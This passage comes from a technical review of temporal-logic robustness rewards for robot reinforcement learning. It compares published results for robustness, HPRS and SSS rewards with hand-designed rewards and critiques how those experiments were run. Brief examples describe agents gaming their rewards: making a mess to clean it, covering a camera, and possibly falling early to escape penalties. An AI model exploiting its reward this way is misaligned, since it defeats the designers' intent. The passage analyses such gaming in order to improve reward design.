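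In the paper's other example, a robot earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, so it learns to make a mess first. A formula such as "eventually always (no rubbish on the floor)" removes that incentive. But a designer could just as easily write "eventually (the robot picks up rubbish)", which a robot in a clean office could satisfy only by first dropping some. If the predicate relies on the robot's camera, the robot could also satisfy the first formula by covering the lens. The logic guarantees that the score matches the formula, but the designer still has to choose the right formula.

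The experiments in these papers couldn't test the broader claim. The 2016 and 2017 versions compared policies by their robustness, which was also the reward used to train one side of the comparison. This shows which policy satisfied the formula better, but an agent that exploited a gap in the formula would also have scored high.

Because robustness is sound, a single trajectory that violates the formula can't earn positive robustness. This guarantee doesn't cover plain sums or averages of margins, or a policy's average robustness over many runs. The more dependable benefit is that other people can read the formula. A colleague can notice that the toaster formula leaves out bread, which would be much harder to see in a weighted sum of distances.

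## Results against hand-designed rewards in robot learning and driving

Few studies have directly compared robustness with hand-designed rewards, and their results conflict. Robustness matched or beat the hand-designed rewards in the earliest study, but in the largest it performed worse on all five tasks with published figures.

### A robot arm and a toaster

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* specifies its tasks in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which has the same kind of predicates and the same minimum and maximum rules as STL, but whose temporal operators need no time limits. In the paper's example, a robot puts a beer in the fridge. There is no obvious time limit for opening the door, and one that is too tight for the hardware would make the task impossible. TLTL also has a "then" operator, which requires one condition to hold at some point before another.

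They first tested a simulated arm with three joints that moves in a plane. In one task, the tip of the arm had to end up within 0.2 units of a goal without entering either of two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, never return to any of them, and avoid three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two hand-designed ones:

- a discrete reward, which paid 5 for reaching the goal (or for visiting the goals in the right order) and −2 for being inside an obstacle
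- a continuous reward, which was a weighted sum of distances to the goals and obstacles

The weights in the continuous reward came from a grid search, and the reported result is the best from that search. All the agents learned by relative entropy policy search, an algorithm that runs a batch of episodes and moves the policy towards the best ones. Each combination had four training runs with different random seeds.

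On the single-goal task, the tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness. On the three-goal task, robustness was clearly better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward because it so rarely received any. The hand-designed rewards give feedback at every step, so the researchers also tried them with a version of the algorithm that uses this feedback, but it helped only slightly.

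They compared all the policies by robustness, although only some of them had been trained with it as their reward. They chose it because the rewards have different scales and positive robustness guarantees success. But they plotted average robustness, not the share of successful episodes, so a policy that succeeded just as often with smaller margins would have looked worse.

The measure also gave no credit for reaching the goal early. The goal part of the first formula is "eventually always (distance to goal < 0.2)". Each starting step has a value, the worst margin from that step to the end, and the score is the best of these values. A later starting step leaves fewer margins in the minimum, so the last step gives the best value. This part of the score is therefore 0.2 minus the final distance, and an arm gets no more credit for arriving at step 20 of 200 than at step 199. The hand-designed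 rewards favour early arrival because they give reward at every step near the goal.

The second experiment ran the toaster task from the previous section on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. During training, the researchers took the toaster away and penalised the arm for entering the space where it would have stood. Training with each reward took 80 rounds of 10 episodes, or about 80 minutes of motion. In the final test, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on a hand-designed reward failed because it never learned the gripper timing.

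The hand-designed reward was a weak baseline. At each step, it subtracted a multiple of the distance to the slot, added a multiple of the distance to the toaster, and subtracted a multiple of the error in the gripper's position. The slot is part of the toaster, so the first two terms nearly cancel if their weights are similar. The third weight also had to account for a difference in scale, since the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 while the distances were probably about a metre or less. The researchers set all three weights by hand because a full search on a physical robot would have taken too long. They also rescaled the gripper predicates by hand for the robustness reward.

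Ten successes out of ten suggest, with 95% confidence, that this policy succeeds at least 74% of the time. They don't show how often training would produce such a policy, and the paper does not report how many times the researchers trained each policy.

### Safety first, then the target, then comfort

Berducci and colleagues also compute their reward from formal requirements, but they don't combine the requirements with a minimum. Their method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), sorts them into three classes:

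- **Safety** requirements must hold at every step, such as never hitting a wall.
- The **target** is the one thing the robot has to achieve, such as completing a lap.
- **Comfort** requirements should hold as often as possible, such as steering gently.

At each step, the method scores every requirement from 0 to 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A target or comfort requirement also scores 1 if it holds, but otherwise its score falls linearly to 0 at the worst possible margin. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in more important classes, then adds the products to get the potential, Ψ. The agent's reward at each step is the change in Ψ, plus 1 if the target holds.

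Suppose the delivery robot has one comfort requirement, smooth motion, with a constant score of 0.5, and its worst possible goal margin is −5. At 3 m from the goal, the goal margin is −2 and the target score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If the robot is also clear of the person, Ψ = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. At 2 m from the goal, Ψ = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2, so the reward for this step is 0.3. If the robot comes too close to the person on the way, the safety score drops to 0 and so do the other terms. The step then has a reward of −1.9, and the episode ends.

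This reward omits much of what temporal logic can express. It allows only one target and cannot specify an order of visits or a choice between goals. The only deadline is the end of the episode.

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on the same five tasks as the two robustness rewards in the previous section, one of which was the TLTL score of the whole episode. They also tested the original reward that experts had written for each task and a weighted sum of the individual requirements, with either equal weights or weights that decreased from safety to comfort. They trained all the agents with soft actor-critic, with ten runs for each reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe and reached the target, using the better result where a reward had two versions.

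| Task | Experts' reward | Robustness | Weighted sum | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 74% | 32% | 75% | 73% |
| Following a car | 97% | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 72% | 49% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | 45% | 43% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29% | 0% | 3% | 85% |

The experts' reward beat both robustness rewards on every task. HPRS roughly matched the experts' reward on three tasks and did much better on the other two, the lander and rough ground. Berducci and colleagues had added the obstacle to the lander task themselves, so the original reward may not have been designed for it. The lead on rough ground is stronger evidence for HPRS, but training was limited to 3 million steps, and the experts' reward might have caught up with more.

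The success measure is fair to all the rewards because none of the agents trained on it directly. The table reports only averages over ten policies, so a success rate of 45% could mean that every policy succeeds about half the time, or that four or five policies almost always succeed and the rest almost never do. A designer who can train several policies and keep the best would much prefer the second case.

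The follow-up journal article, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), adds three tasks: a cart-pole with an obstacle, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In the cart-pole task, the agent must let the pole tip far enough to pass under the obstacle, so the comfort requirement of keeping it upright conflicts with the target. According to the article, HPRS came within 5% of the best reward on all eight tasks, and the two robustness rewards consistently did worse than the experts' reward.

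### Why the robustness rewards lost

Berducci and colleagues blame both delayed rewards and the masking discussed in the previous section. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each problem contributed.

The weighted sum used the same requirements as the robustness rewards but gave credit for each one separately. On the first three tasks, it did far better than robustness and often about as well as HPRS, so giving credit for each requirement at every step may have been enough for these tasks. On the two walking tasks, the weighted sum did about as badly as robustness. HPRS may have done better there because it prioritizes some requirements over others, although it also differs from the weighted sum in that it rewards changes in the score.

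A third possible reason is the formula itself. The journal article describes the TLTL baseline's specification as the conjunction of the task's requirements. In the driving task, these include two comfort requirements, staying above a minimum speed and keeping the steering angle small. The article notes that a car that obeys both can't get round a tight bend. If the conjunction treated comfort requirements as conditions that must always hold, no safe lap could have had positive robustness. As with the delivery robot behind the closed door, a collision might then bring no extra penalty. HPRS avoids this by treating comfort as optional. A designer who uses robustness can avoid it too by leaving comfort out of the formula and adding it as a small separate reward.

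The choice of learning algorithm may matter as much as the reward. The arm and toaster experiments optimized robustness with a version of relative entropy policy search that needs only one score per episode. Soft actor-critic must predict future rewards from the current state, which is much harder when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Berducci and colleagues also tuned the algorithm's settings on the experts' reward, which favors that reward. They wrote their own versions of the robustness baselines and acknowledge that this makes exact reproduction difficult.

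These results are therefore evidence against using robustness as a single score for a long list of requirements when the agent has no memory. HPRS also computes its reward from formal predicates, so the results are not evidence against that approach in general.

### Why the comfort requirements changed the driving

Like other potential-based rewards, HPRS should leave the best policy unchanged. Without the potential, the reward pays only for the target, so a perfectly trained agent should have no reason to drive comfortably. Yet when Berducci and colleagues trained the lap-driving agents with and without the comfort requirements, the difference was large:

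| Share of time that the car | Without comfort | With comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below the maximum speed | 36% | 99% |
| Changed its commands smoothly | 32% | 70% |
| Steered gently | 8% | 27% |
| Stayed above the minimum speed | 89% | 48% |

The agents may not have finished learning. Another explanation is that the guarantee doesn't apply to the reward they trained on. The proof is for undiscounted returns, but the agents used a discount factor γ of 0.99, and the published reward, Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state), omits the γ that the discounted guarantee needs. Summing the discounted rewards leaves an extra (1 − γ) × Ψ for each intermediate state, so the agent in effect receives 1% of its current potential, including the comfort terms, at every step.

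If the code follows the published formula, the missing γ accidentally gave the agents a real incentive to drive comfortably, and the discount factor determines how much comfort counts relative to progress. A designer who wants comfort would do better to restore the γ and reward comfort explicitly.

### From simulation to model race cars

Berducci and colleagues also put two HPRS policies on one-tenth-scale F1TENTH cars. One policy drove laps of a narrow 21 m track. The other followed a second car round a 13.5 m track, as in adaptive cruise control. The cars measured their surroundings with a laser scanner and updated their speed and steering angle ten times a second. During training in simulation, the researchers randomised properties such as sensor noise and motor strength so that the policies would not depend on exact values.

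The article shows a full lap and describes the car-following behaviour as safe, but it doesn't report how many laps the cars attempted or completed. The researchers ran only policies trained with HPRS on the cars, so we can't tell whether the reward made the transfer easier, as they suggest, or whether a policy trained on the experts' reward with the same randomisation would have worked equally well. Smooth commands help on real motors, so the comfort requirements may have contributed to the transfer.

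The driving study by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't settle the question for real traffic either, because it tested a planner instead of a learning agent.

### A new score for walking and running robots

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, ask a narrower question: if the reward comes from an STL formula, which semantics should compute it? They propose one called smoothened-summation-subtraction (SSS). It starts from the average of the conjuncts and subtracts a penalty when they are far apart. For n values, the score for "and" is

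(sum of the values − δ × erf(μδ)) / n

where δ is a smooth approximation of the gap between the largest and smallest values, μ is a positive constant, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. "Always" uses the same rule over time steps, and "or" and "eventually" add the penalty instead of subtracting it.

With μ = 0.3, the values 1, 1 and 3 score 1.26, and the values 1, 1 and 1.5 score 1.14, although the minimum is 1 in both cases. SSS therefore rewards improving a conjunct that isn't the worst, but it isn't sound. If the delivery robot reaches the goal with a margin of 0.4 but passes 0.3 m from the person, its clearance margin is −0.2. If SSS combines these two margins, the score is (0.2 − 0.6 × erf(0.18))/2 ≈ 0.04, which is positive even though the robot broke its safety requirement. The problem is worse if SSS also replaces the minimum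 in "always clearance", because clearance margins of 1.5, 0.7, −0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 then give that requirement alone a score of 0.52.

Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound, because an agent can learn good behaviour from a formula so strict that its score never turns positive. Agents can learn this way, but that only shows that the score's sign doesn't have to be correct, not that ranking a violation above a success is harmless.

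Like the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas, SSS can decrease when the margin of one requirement improves. If one of two conjuncts stays at 0 while the other rises, the score climbs to 0.40 when the second reaches about 1.8, then drops to 0.30 when the second reaches 3. Like β, the constant μ has to suit the units of the margins.

They tested five semantics on six simulated robots from Gym, a standard collection of learning tasks. Each formula required the robot to reach a modest speed within a few steps. For every robot except HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that can't fall over, it also limited the robot's posture. For the one-legged Hopper, the formula was

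eventually[0,15] (speed > 0.5) **and** always[0,20] (height > 0.7 **and** |angle| < 1)

At each step, the agent received the score of the most recent part of its trajectory. The table gives the average result on Gym's own hand-designed reward, which mainly measures forward progress and was not used to train any of the agents.

| Robot | Minimum | AGM | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | SSS |
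|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,755 | 7,716 | 1,850 | 9,048 | 10,454 |
| Hopper | 2,505 | 2,197 | 32 | 2,745 | 3,153 |
| Ant (four legs) | 14 | 367 | −12 | 150 | 967 |
| Walker (two legs) | 2,057 | −2 | 44 | 414 | 3,333 |
| Swimmer | −40 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 179 |
| Humanoid | 5,396 | 6,352 | 5,060 | 5,505 | 7,055 |

SSS ranked first on every robot. It kept the five robots with safety requirements safe in at least 99 of 100 test episodes, so its lack of soundness did no visible harm. The minimum was equally safe. AGM and log-sum-exp failed the safety requirement in every episode on both Hopper and Walker.

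The formulas partly explain why agents trained on the minimum were slower. The ant's height has to stay between 0.2 and 1, so its height margin can't exceed 0.4. At a speed of 0.6, its speed margin is also 0.4, so going faster can't raise the minimum. For the humanoid, this happens at a speed of 1. An average keeps rising with speed well beyond these points. Gym's reward also rises with speed, so comparing agents by it favours those trained on the average.

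The minimum scored slightly higher than SSS in standard robustness on Ant and Humanoid, and clearly higher on Walker (0.71 against 0.59). Singh and Saha overlook Walker in their list of robots on which SSS did not have the highest robustness. A designer who wants a fast robot could write a higher speed into the formula. The limit that a safety requirement puts on the score doesn't explain everything, because HalfCheetah has no such requirement and the minimum still did much worse there.

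### Problems with the rival scores

Singh and Saha tuned constants only for SSS. They chose μ after trials on Hopper and confirmed the choice on the same six robots used in the final comparison. For log-sum-exp, they took β = 1 from earlier work on other tasks. With this setting, "always" over 21 steps with a margin of 0.5 at every step scores 0.5 − ln(21) ≈ −2.5 instead of 0.5. The error is several times larger than the margin, so the poor results for log-sum-exp are weak evidence of how it would perform with a sensible β.

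The AGM results may come from a programming error. In one example, Singh and Saha give Hopper's margins at the first step as −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, report an AGM score of −2.01, and conclude that AGM lacks boundedness. However, AGM can never score below its lowest input, and its definition gives −0.44/3 ≈ −0.15 for these three values.

A further test on Hopper shows that the results are sensitive to the formula. With SSS and slightly shorter time intervals, the agent did best when the required speed was 0.5. With a required speed of 1, it covered a distance of −0.02, scored 3 on Gym's reward, and was never safe. Singh and Saha think the higher requirement forced the robot to hop so fast that it fell, but a robot hopping that fast should have covered some distance before falling.

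Gym ends the episode when Hopper falls, and its reward includes 1 for each step that the robot stays up, so a total of 3 suggests that it fell almost at once. The robot may have learned to end the episode early. With the first-step margins above, raising the required speed from 0.5 to 1 lowers the SSS score from about −0.1 to about −0.5 per step, so standing still is penalized much more heavily, and falling over stops the penalties. If the robot did learn to fall for this reason, this is a published case of the early crash that the previous section derived only from arithmetic. The lengths of the training episodes would show whether it did.

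The reported uncertainty is also misleading. Singh and Saha tested each controller from 100 random starting points but don't say how many controllers they trained, and results could vary widely between training runs. Their main table gives SSS a score of 10,454 on HalfCheetah after a million steps, but a later table gives 7,913 for the same number of steps, without explanation. The lower score would put SSS behind the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas. The main table had already appeared in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Saha, 2022), so the later article does not independently confirm those results.

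Finally, the study included no agent trained on Gym's own reward. Its results can therefore suggest which STL semantics works best on these robots, but not whether any of them beats Gym's reward.

### How strong the evidence is

| Study and task | Compared with | Measure | Training runs per reward | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, arm with one goal | Discrete reward, tuned distance reward | Robustness | 4 | Robustness about equal to the distance reward | Simulation |
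| Same study, arm with three goals in order | Discrete reward, tuned distance reward | Robustness | 4 | Robustness clearly better | Simulation |
| Same study, bread in a toaster | Hand-tuned distance and gripper reward | Successes in 10 trials | Not stated | Robustness 10 out of 10, other reward failed | Hardware |
| Berducci and colleagues, five driving, landing and walking tasks | Experts' rewards | Safe and reached the target | 10 | Robustness worse on all five, HPRS equal or better | Simulation |
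| Berducci and colleagues, model race cars | Nothing | Demonstration | Not stated | HPRS policies drove a lap and followed a car | Hardware |
| Singh and Saha, six walking, running and swimming robots | Other STL semantics only | Gym's reward, distance, safety | Not stated | SSS first on Gym's reward for all six | Simulation |

In every comparison, the researchers' own method came first, tied for first, or came very close. This is common in machine learning and need not involve dishonesty, because people understand their own method best and notice sooner when it isn't working. The effect could be large. The whole-episode TLTL reward did well when its inventors tested it and badly when another group did, although the tasks and algorithms also changed.

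Differences between the tasks may explain when robustness works better than a hand-designed reward. Its clearest success in simulation was on a task with three goals in a fixed order, where a weighted sum of distances cannot easily express what the arm should do next. It did worse than hand-designed rewards on tasks with almost no order but up to seven simultaneous requirements, some of them conflicting. This makes sense because temporal operators can express order, which a weighted sum lacks, while robustness combines simultaneous requirements by taking their minimum, which is a poor way to balance many preferences. But the pattern rests on a handful of tasks, and no study has varied order and the number of requirements separately.

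More recent methods for complicated sequences don't fill this gap. The tests of *TGPO* and tube rewards described earlier didn't include a hand-designed reward, so they don't show how much better or worse a carefully designed one would have done.

### What a fair comparison would require

Each reward in a comparison should get the same number of trial runs for tuning, including tuning of the hand-designed reward's weights, the predicate scales, constants such as β and μ, and the learning algorithm's settings. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* warns that training is so sensitive to algorithm settings and reward weights that they can obscure the effect of a single reward term. Ideally, someone who wants the hand-designed reward to win should tune it.

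If the agent trained on robustness needs the time left or its best margin so far as input, the agent trained on the hand-designed reward should get them too. Otherwise the comparison measures the benefit of memory. Each reward should also be tested with at least two kinds of algorithm, one that learns from whole episodes and one that learns from single steps.

Researchers should compare policies trained on STL robustness with those trained on hand-designed rewards, using measures that neither was trained on. As in the audit described earlier, these should include the satisfaction rate and a result from outside the formula, such as lap time. Both rewards must aim at the same task, and researchers should choose the measures before training.

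Comparing rewards requires enough separately trained policies for each one, because testing a single policy 100 times tells us little about the reward that produced it. If we train ten policies with each reward and count how many reach a chosen standard, a result of 8 against 4 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.17), while 9 against 3 probably isn't (p ≈ 0.02). With four runs per reward, we can detect only the largest differences. The report should show the result for each policy, because we can't tell from the average whether a few runs failed completely.

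An experiment with the delivery robot could compare four rewards: a tuned hand-designed reward, robustness at the end of the episode, the change in prefix robustness at each step, and a weighted sum of the same capped margins. The second and third have the same total apart from a constant, so without discounting, any difference in results between them would come from the timing of the reward. If the weighted sum is also given as changes at each step, comparing it with the third reward would help show what taking the minimum contributes. Repeating the test with more goals in order, and separately with more requirements at once, would show when a formula starts to help.

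Researchers should test the policies trained with each reward on the same physical robot, in random order and from the same starting positions, and report every attempt. Even 20 attempts per policy would be more informative than a video of one successful lap.
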